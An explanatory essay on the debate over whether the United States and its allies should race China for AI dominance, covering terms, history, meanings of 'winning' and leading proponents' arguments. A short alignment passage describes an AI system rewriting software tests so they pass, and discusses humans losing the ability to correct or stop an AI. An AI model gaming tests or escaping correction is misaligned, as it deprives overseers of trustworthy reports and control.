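# The case for American and Western dominance in AI over China, and the case against it

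## The terms, and how talk of an AI race with China began

Many American officials, technology executives and security analysts believe that the United States and its allies must stay decisively ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that the most capable AI will bring so much economic and military power that the country that falls behind will have to accept the other's terms. Critics dispute most steps of that reasoning, and some think trying to win is more dangerous than losing.

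### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. The model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, was close to the frontier when it appeared in 2022 and is far behind it now. Companies train and run such models with *compute*, or computing power, which comes chiefly from advanced chips working together in data centres. Chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, so a government can try to stop them at a border. Much of American policy towards China relies on this, because ideas and code are much harder to stop.

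*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. One such system could draft a merger contract, design a bridge and plan a vaccine trial, each to the standard of a leading professional. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Business Today's *What is 'superintelligence'?* traces the idea to the 1950s and to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" able to design machines cleverer than itself. Academics have used the word "superintelligence" in roughly this sense since the 1990s, according to a Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *Ο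 Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in a 1998 paper as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The idea of an *intelligence explosion* also comes from Good's machine. It means the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems improved AI in a self-reinforcing loop. For example, an AI system might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which would be better at research and so find the next improvement sooner. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could run through hardware as well as software, since AI could help design chips and expand the factories that make them. They think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do inside AI companies.

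Nobody knows whether or when any of this will happen. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much closer, and a few people maintain that AGI is already here. Some also doubt that there will be an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the whole hypothesis, while the political scientist James Fearon makes the more practical objection that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. The doubt matters for the race argument because a country that reaches AGI a few months early gains far more if an explosion follows than if it does not.

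*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It can fail in mundane ways, as when a programmer asks a system to make a piece of software pass its tests and the system rewrites the tests. *Loss of control* is the extreme failure, in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where a person directs the harm, and it would also harm the country that built the system. VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster, reported that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, voiced this worry in November 2026, writing that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

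The last term, *security dilemma*, comes from the study of international relations. It describes a situation in which one state's efforts to be safer make another feel less safe and provoke a response. For example, a country builds a missile shield to protect itself, and its neighbour, seeing its own deterrent weakened, builds more missiles. Both end up poorer and no safer. AI may worsen the problem because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. A rival who can't measure the other side's systems has to guess, and is likely to overestimate them when tensions are high.

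### The other "super intelligence"

In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would from then on replace "artificial" with "super" because it was more accurate, according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. On 29 September he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers.

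So far, only the name has changed. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing federal law. That definition is broad enough that it may well cover an ordinary email filter. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order alters no statute and binds no private company. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

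The spelling of a term doesn't reliably show which meaning a speaker intends. In a single story, VOA explained "SI" as what is commonly known as AI, reported Wang's essay about superintelligence in the technical sense of a machine that outthinks humanity, and quoted Trump as "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". Trump was claiming a lead in the AI that already exists, but the argument over who gets there first is largely about superintelligence in the technical sense.

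### From AlphaGo to "whoever wins AI, wins"

Talk of an AI race with China began with Go, a board game of Chinese origin. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol, years earlier than many had expected a computer to win at the game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, and the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and aimed for China to become a world centre of AI innovation by 2030.

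Western writers soon linked the two events by calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a burst of spending on science in 1957. In his book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an entrepreneur who invests in Chinese AI companies, applied the phrase to Ke Jie's defeat. John Kerry, the former secretary of state, did the same, telling a Paris conference that the match "lit a fire under China". Kerry thought Beijing was unwise to announce its ambition at all because, as the NZ Herald quoted him, "the announcement was heard in Washington and elsewhere."

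The link between the games and the plan is plausible, but the evidence is thin. An article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2017), supports it by citing two professors who advised the Chinese government and told the *New York Times* that the matches had galvanised politicians. The timing suggests that the games encouraged the plan more than they caused it, since the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's last game, which is very little time for a government to draft national targets for the next thirteen years from scratch.

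In July 2017 Americans heard a more warlike message than the one Beijing had published. The plan's aims were to catch up in research and then to lead in innovation, but Axios' headline was *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Six weeks later, on 1 September, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. People have quoted this in discussions of AI ever since, but they usually leave out that he also said he would not like to see anyone hold a monopoly and that Russia would share its know-how if it led.

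By the end of the decade, an American paper had set out the idea in full. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, from the Belfer Center, Harvard's centre for international security, called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and said the United States "can and must win" the contest. The race it described was very different from the one people argue about in 2026. Its evidence was mobile payments (900 million Chinese users of WeChat Pay, against 22 million Americans on Apple Pay), facial recognition, speech software, drones and patents. It ranked brain power above computing power as an ingredient of success, and predicted that China's advantage would come from its enormous supply of data. It treated machines with "intelligence vastly superior to humans" as a special danger that both countries would face, rather than as the prize.

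In 2017 the stakes of the race had been market share and patents, but two events in the autumn of 2022 changed what it was about. On 7 October the Biden administration imposed the first broad export controls (legal limits on sales abroad) on advanced AI chips and chip-making tools bound for China, betting that compute would matter more than data. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a single program that could write essays, answer legal questions and produce working code. Officials could now discuss AGI, a machine that could do nearly everything, without embarrassment. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a state-backed programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

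On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public system on many reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", now applying the comparison to the United States instead of China, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

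The White House's new language predates that shock. On 23 January, four days before the market fell, Trump signed an order on AI that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In his first term, in 2019, he had signed an order on maintaining American *leadership*, but the White House has kept the new term since. An AI Action Plan to the same end followed in July 2025. In November he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, with an order that places America "in a race for global technology dominance" and is reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still included the aim that the United States should continue "to dominate globally". Company leaders used similar language. In August Mark Zuckerberg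 of Meta wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote this line as part of the same narrative, though they doubt that China is yet racing for superintelligence.

Trump gave the shortest version in September 2026, after a week of public warnings from people inside the AI industry. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had just left the American company Anthropic, said that the people building these systems privately thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trump's answer to reporters was that whoever wins AI wins, according to Bolt (2026), *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, on the conservative site Townhall. He also wrote it in capitals, adding that America was ahead of China and would stay there. On 14 September he dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world as a "HOAX",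 according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. By then the slogan was still used as a reason for Americans to outrun China, but it had also become a reply to those at home who wanted to slow down.

Trump's sentence, unlike Putin's, does not specify what the winner of AI wins, and that vagueness is probably part of its appeal.

### "We win and they lose"

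Some of the analysts who want victory over China take the Cold War as their model, and in particular a private remark by Ronald Reagan. In January 1977, four years before he became president, Reagan spoke with Richard Allen, a foreign policy specialist who would later be his national security adviser. By Allen's account, which the Hoover Institution published, Reagan said that his idea of policy towards the Soviet Union was simple, and that some would call it simplistic: "We win and they lose."

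The popular form, "we win, they lose", shortens this slightly. Other versions also circulate. In a Hoover Institution interview with the historian Will Inboden, the host read one from Inboden's book that begins "My theory of the Cold War is simple." All of them appear to go back to Allen, the only other person in the conversation he describes, who wrote the account cited here about two decades later. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but the wording comes from his memory.

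Reagan's approach struck Allen as new. He wrote that he and his colleagues had until then thought only of *managing* the relationship with Moscow. Reagan believed that American strength and creativity could outdistance the Soviets, without a war, until they withdrew from the contest or even collapsed.

In 2024 two works applied Reagan's contrast to China. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, and Dan Negrea, a State Department official in Trump's first term, used Reagan's phrase as the title of their book, *We Win, They Lose: Republican Foreign Policy and the New Cold War*. They try to combine Reagan's foreign policy with Trump's, and they treat China as the main opponent in a cold war that America should aim to win. That spring Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had led the House select committee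 on the Chinese Communist Party, published "No Substitute for Victory" in *Foreign Affairs*. They criticized the Biden administration's policy of managing competition with Beijing and argued that the competition "must be won, not managed".

Neither work is mainly about AI. What they bring to the AI debate is the view that settling for a stable balance with China is a failure of nerve, and that a country with a technological lead should press it until the other side gives up. This view depends on a disputed reading of the Cold War. The historian Max Boot, a biographer of Reagan, calls it a "myth" that Reagan won, and gives much of the credit for the peaceful ending to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. A former aide to Reagan's director of central intelligence answered him in The Cipher Brief's *Reagan Did Win the Cold War*. If Boot is right, the Cold War is weaker support for trying to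 outrun a rival than it seems, because that strategy would have needed a leader like Gorbachev on the other side to end well.

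## What "winning" could mean

In early 2025 three leading members of the Trump administration described America's goal in AI in three ways. Trump's January order called for "dominance". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI should remain "the gold standard worldwide". In May David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason for selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* opens with all three remarks. These are different goals, since a country can make the best product in the world without dominating anybody. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, has written that to prevail over China in technology "Washington needs a clear definition of success".

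A *lead* is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, in time or capability. *Dominance* is a position so far ahead that rivals cannot effectively contest it. Much of the disagreement about winning arises because people treat evidence of a lead as evidence of dominance.

### Five things people call winning

The plainest meaning of winning is having the best model, as measured by tests of what models can do. A side can lose that lead within months. In July 2026, Sacks warned that America was in danger of losing the race after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, an evaluation platform, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

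Such leads erode partly because a success shows competitors what is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept quiet about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) use the episode to argue that a leader who speeds up often makes its rivals speed up too. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, called the frontier "a moving target" in an interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). He thought Chinese companies were then about six months behind.

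Sacks has also defined winning commercially, as having the most users and customers worldwide. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reported him telling an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had about 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won". He said the same share for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and chips, would mean that America had done something very wrong. MeriTalk reported that on another occasion he applied the 80% to global compute. Kahl and Mitre quote a third version in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, in which 80% of the world uses the American "tech stack" (the chips, data centres and models together).

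These tests can give different results. Kahl estimated in late 2025 that about 75% of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by American companies, so on the compute test America had nearly won. A count of the people who use free Chinese models might look much worse for America. Arbel and Tokson point out that users can switch when something cheaper appears, because AI models have few *network effects*, the advantage a product gains when each new user makes it more useful to the others. A country that has built its data centres around one company's chips can't switch so easily.

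In the military sense, winning means having the stronger AI-equipped armed forces. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, uses this sense when he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). Short of a war, nobody can be sure who has won. Officials can count drones and deployed systems, but those counts don't show how well the systems would work against an enemy trying to fool them. Whether such an advantage lasts depends on what it consists of, since software spreads faster than hardware that is difficult to make. Arbel and Tokson concede that America has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, because copying one takes factories and manufacturing know-how that rivals lack.

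A *decisive strategic advantage* is an advantage large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. By this standard, a country would have won when its rivals could no longer stop it even by joining forces. Nick Bostrom defines the term using the phrase "complete world domination", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had something like this in mind when he wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

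A country that gained such an advantage might lose it if it held back and let others catch up. Arbel and Tokson think the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted for good. People who speak of winning in this sense rarely mention that the winner would have to do one of these things.

The last meaning is setting the values and rules that AI follows. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, wanted to ensure that "American values are the values of the world". Kahl has a more specific worry, that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, or repeat the party line. His master's students, writing memos on a crisis in the South China Sea, asked one American and one Chinese model how China would respond and got very different answers. Nobody has proposed a threshold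 for winning in this sense, as Sacks did with his 80%. A win could also be undone, because whoever adopts a technology can change it. American engineers built the internet to resist central control, but China turned its own part of it into a tool for surveillance and censorship.

### Why a race needs a finishing line

Racing means putting the goal of beating a rival to powerful AI above caution. This can be reasonable if a country can reach a point where it can stop racing and keep its advantage, because a year of safety testing skipped to get there is skipped only once. If there is no such point, skipping the year gains the country a lead of a few months, and it has to skip testing again the next year to keep that lead.

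Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined end, and that only a decisive strategic advantage provides one. They write that "there is no GDP race". They also say that losing would be much less bad without such an advantage, because the winner couldn't dominate the other countries, at least if they acted together, and the others might eventually catch up. On their account, a country that merely wants a bigger AI industry than China's is competing, which is sensible enough, but not racing.

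Countries have fallen behind in GDP for very long periods, even though there may be no GDP race. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could repeat what happened after the Industrial Revolution, when the industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. That divergence didn't depend on any country reaching a particular threshold first. Small differences in growth were enough because they compound. If two equal economies grow at 2% and 3% a year, the faster one is over 60% larger after fifty years.

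This is the best reason to think that one side can still lose an open-ended competition for decades. But the Council's own figures suggest that the danger is smaller. The estimates it collects of how much AI will raise GDP run from about 1% to more than 45%. The middle ones, from forecasters such as Oxford Economics and Goldman Sachs, lie between about 2% and 7%, while a 2010 study put the gain from the IT revolution at roughly 14% in the United States. The IT revolution did not bring a second Great Divergence. The Council describes the past 25 years as a period of convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. However, the Council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, and the figures would be far larger if AI could do all human work.

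Even a real risk of long decline is a better argument for steady investment than for haste. A country avoids falling behind over fifty years by building power stations, training workers and getting its companies to use the technology, and arriving six months early contributes little to that. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, similarly says that America should try to "win the AI future" instead of the AI race. He notes that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

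Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* and answers that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in 1945, because the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one before America did. He finds it less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. If he is right, being first mattered as much because of the war as because of the weapon. A few months' lead in AI could then decide a great deal if America and China were already fighting for survival, but much less if they were still competing for advantage.

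### Competitions with more than one winner

*The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl's January 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, rejects the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor". Kahl sees separate contests over the most capable models, over chips and data centres, over the technology and standards other countries adopt, and over AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. A country can lead in one without leading in the others. America leads narrowly in models and widely in compute, but China is far ahead in robots. Kahl told Chivvis that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, against some 35,000 in the United States. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies selling the best AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines. He thinks Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia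 sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers has made this more likely.

Kahl still thinks the outcome matters. He and Mitre warned that America could win the race to the frontier and still lose the broader contest. But he rejects the goal he attributes to Matt Pottinger, of containing China and waiting for its system to collapse, as infeasible and probably reckless.

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, is more hawkish than Kahl but just as doubtful about a single winner. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Drexel (2026) asks how the rivalry will shape AI's values. People who believe in the first model, "breakaway dominance", expect values to spread with power, as British law and language spread with the power Britain gained from steam engines, so they see no need to think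 about values separately. In the second, "encoded values", each side deliberately builds its principles into the products it spreads. In the third, "emergent control regimes", rivals slowly build shared rules, as America and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

Drexel thinks Washington focuses far too much on breakaway dominance. America's atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and he credits clever nuclear diplomacy more than that monopoly for the eventual victory over the Soviet Union. He sees diplomacy as a way of competing. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech prepared the way for international controls, and it also drew the Soviets into building reactors for other countries at high cost. Yet Drexel also calls the Manhattan Project indispensable, because an adversary getting the bomb first would have been catastrophic. So although his history is good evidence that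 a lead doesn't last, it does little to show that being first is unimportant.

### Two test cases

In its AI Action Plan, whose introduction CNAS (2025) reproduced, the administration promises victory "just like we won the space race". The Moon race had a finishing line only because the American government went looking for one. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether there was any space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win" (*Memorandum for Vice President*, 1961). NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, doubted that the Soviets had a very great head start towards a crewed Moon landing (*Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*). On 28 April Johnson named such a landing, by 1966 or 1967, as the first dramatic project in which America could beat them (*Evaluation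 of Space Program*, 1961). Kennedy then asked Congress for more than $22 billion.

America won the race to the Moon in 1969, and no other country can ever be first. But the landing gave it no power over the Soviet Union, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) notes that both countries then gave up sending people further into space for decades. A government that declared AGI its finish line could have the same experience, and experts might also disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

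A contest can matter without ending in dominance, so Axios goes too far when it calls the AI race largely "a convenient fiction" without an outcome that matters. A country's models could always be second-best and still be the most widely used in the world. Drexel fears something close to this, with cheap Chinese AI that follows the party line driving out slightly better American products. Kahl already sees little difference between the two countries' best models for everyday jobs such as summarizing documents or writing routine code, so many buyers would have no reason to pay more.

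If winning means having the best model, that country has lost. It has won on users, though not necessarily on money, since a company can give its models away. If those models run on American chips in American data centres, America could pass Sacks's compute test while most of the world got its answers from Chinese AI. The country is probably ahead on values, but less securely than it seems, because a foreign company can download a model and retrain it. The popularity of its models is almost no evidence of whose armed forces are stronger. It also has no decisive strategic advantage, since commercial popularity would not stop a rival with better AI from defending itself. Someone could therefore truthfully say that the country was winning or that it was losing, depending on which meaning they used.

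### How the meaning slides

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a national strategy from the consultancy American Global Strategies, argues for winning by global adoption. The firm calls the AI race "a marathon, not a sprint" and wants America to win on quantity and price as well as performance. It favours light regulation and few export controls, and expects whoever ends up with the largest AI industry to have a significant presence in the Chinese market.

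The firm's evidence about adoption is largely commercial: China gives good models away, has lower production costs and trains half the world's AI engineers. But the firm describes much larger stakes, saying that the lead in AI is critical to winning wars, that China expects to supplant America as the leading power, and that Beijing could come to control the world's key networks. These claims may be true, but the figures on price and engineers don't establish them. The firm's policy also fits only the commercial meaning of winning, because a government that expected the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage would hardly want its companies to expand in the rival's market.

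Officials also move from one meaning of "winning" to another, but more quickly. The AI Action Plan says in one sentence that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain military benefits. The Council of Economic Advisers writes of "establishing global dominance through technology exports", although exports only show that foreign customers are buying, and those customers can switch suppliers. Vance has warned that if America paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

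Replacing the word "win" with what the speaker has evidence for can show that an argument uses the word in two senses. Suppose someone argues that China is winning in AI, that whoever wins will rule the world, and that America therefore shouldn't slow down for safety. If the evidence is that Chinese models are gaining users in Africa, the argument is that China is gaining those users and that whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage will rule the world. Both claims could be true, but the conclusion about safety wouldn't follow, because the argument doesn't show that gaining the users leads to the advantage.

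## The argument for American dominance, premise by premise

The strongest argument for racing China uses "winning" in its most extreme sense, a decisive strategic advantage. Its advocates rarely set it out step by step, but the best of them would probably accept this version:

1. Very powerful AI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. A Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with that advantage would threaten the security and liberty of everyone else.
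4. China is racing to build such AI, or soon will be.
5. If the West held back, China would not do the same.

The West must therefore get there first, and by a safe margin.

Three of the premises are factual claims, though mostly about the future: that powerful AI is near, that it would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that China is racing for it. The claim about the CCP combines a prediction of what Chinese leaders would do with such power and a value judgment that this would be worse than the alternatives. The claim that China wouldn't match Western restraint is about strategy, because what Beijing does depends partly on what it expects Washington to do.

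The conclusion also depends on assumptions that aren't on the list: that America can get a safe margin, that trying to get one won't bring on something as bad as losing, and that America would use the power better than China would. Someone who fears American power as much as Chinese power could accept every factual premise and still reject the conclusion.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the fullest version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on AGI. He tentatively dates AGI to about 2027 and expects an intelligence explosion to follow. Billions of automated scientists could then do a century of military research in less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years might matter as much as a lead of decades once did.

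Aschenbrenner illustrates such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

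Unlike Iraq, though, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would probably defeat those too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. None of this exists, and his confidence comes from the pace of research he expects. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. The answer depends on whether being first gives a decisive and lasting advantage.

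Aschenbrenner was more cautious about China than many people who cite him. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up" to AGI, and didn't claim that China was already racing for it. He argued that China could then catch up quickly, because it could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, an earlier AI chip, and in ten years had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. It could also steal the ideas it lacked, because security at American AI companies was so poor. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that telling this story makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. That raises the question of whether China is racing for AGI, and if so, whether it would have done so without American encouragement.

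He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good. He argues that a country that cheated and secretly reached superintelligence first might gain everything, whereas secretly building more nuclear weapons under the arms control of the 1980s gained a superpower very little, since each side still had thousands.

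The premise about a decisive advantage therefore explains why victory would be worth having, and it's also his main reason for thinking that restraint would fail. If the advantage turned out to be modest, there would be less to gain from cheating, and a treaty would look less fanciful.

He wants America to lead by about two years, partly so that it could spend some of that time on safety. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He takes this idea from nuclear policy, in which America offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs.

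### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a gentler version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its AI to gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually be better off accepting the same offer.

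Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal at the end, whereas Amodei would offer the benefits to other countries much earlier and use their support to put pressure on China. Amodei also asks for less at first, since the coalition's advantage could be "just a temporary one". But his hopes are at least as high, because he imagines an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. He doesn't think AI will bring this about by itself, and sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace.

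The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. His objection is mainly about how racing affects AI safety, because he doubts that anyone could control what such a race produced.

By January 2026 Amodei was making the argument with more urgency. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it could be only one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he worried that once each generation of AI could build the next, the leader might get too far ahead for others to catch up. He wasn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with such AI, and thought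 the stakes were too high to rely on them.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that tighter export controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones could give America and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic had already made chips the centre of its case in Washington. Its witness at a Senate hearing in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), said that the most significant factor within America's control was access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

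Like Kahl, the company rejects the idea of a finish line. But it expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and wants democracies to be ahead when it does, so a particular date still matters in its argument.

### Altman and Andreessen

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the choice sound simpler in his July 2024 essay for The Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024). He asked what kind of world people are going to live in. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports his answer as a contest between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI". Altman wanted a global coalition led by the United States, and told Axios (2024) that he wasn't seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" from government.

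Altman proposed four steps: stronger security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade diplomacy for AI and new models for global norms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* quotes him as saying that security would ensure "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models". Partnerships between government and companies would provide the infrastructure, giving American firms more computing power. Altman's own firm needed that computing power more than almost anybody, though that doesn't make him wrong. All four steps would also make sense if AI turned out to be only an important industry.

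Marc Andreessen had gone further a year earlier in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (buchman.co.il), writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He expected China to spread its AI wherever it runs 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or has popular apps such as TikTok. His remedy, as Fortune (2023) reported, was for companies, researchers and the state to join forces until America and its allies had "absolute global dominance" in AI. He ended with Reagan's slogan, "We win, they lose."

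His argument is about whose AI the world adopts. It hardly depends on superintelligence, since 5G networks and consumer apps spread over years without any intelligence explosion. He also differs from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both take the dangers of the technology itself seriously, in ranking Chinese dominance above all of those dangers. He can now argue for this view in government as a member of the council that advises the president on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

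### "Anything short of dominance is defeat"

One of the most absolute statements of the case for dominance is *America Is Winning the AI Race*, published in late 2025 by The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute. It says that America is well ahead, with $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, but that the CCP hides so much that America could be surprised, as it was by DeepSeek. It concludes that "the only safe margin is a widening one" and that "anything short of dominance is defeat".

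Secrecy is a reasonable argument for keeping a lead, because a country that can't see its rival clearly should allow for error, but it's a weak argument for a lead that must grow forever. A lead large enough to absorb a surprise last year could be large enough this year too. The essay also gets its main example of a surprise partly wrong, since it credits Nvidia with DeepSeek's research paper on R1.

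In Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyere of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, describe a different threat from China, which they say wants to spread good, cheap AI so widely that the rest of the world comes to depend on it. In their view, China "is not competing to develop the best AI technologies." They would therefore protect the American market from Chinese products and have American companies release their technology openly, so that it spreads too. If they are right about China's aims, reaching superintelligence first wouldn't counter this threat.

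Meanwhile, the two company leaders had begun to worry more about the speed of AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which AI models improve. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he still wanted to widen the lead over China through chip controls and tighter security, but did not resolve the tension between widening it and slowing down.

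He seems to have changed his mind about cooperation. In January he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on bioweapons. In September he proposed trying to coordinate with China in stages, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Altman endorsed the September proposal within 48 hours. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he now names two great risks: humans losing control of AI, and too much power ending up with one person or company. An American company could cause either, so these risks don't fit a simple contest between democratic and authoritarian AI.

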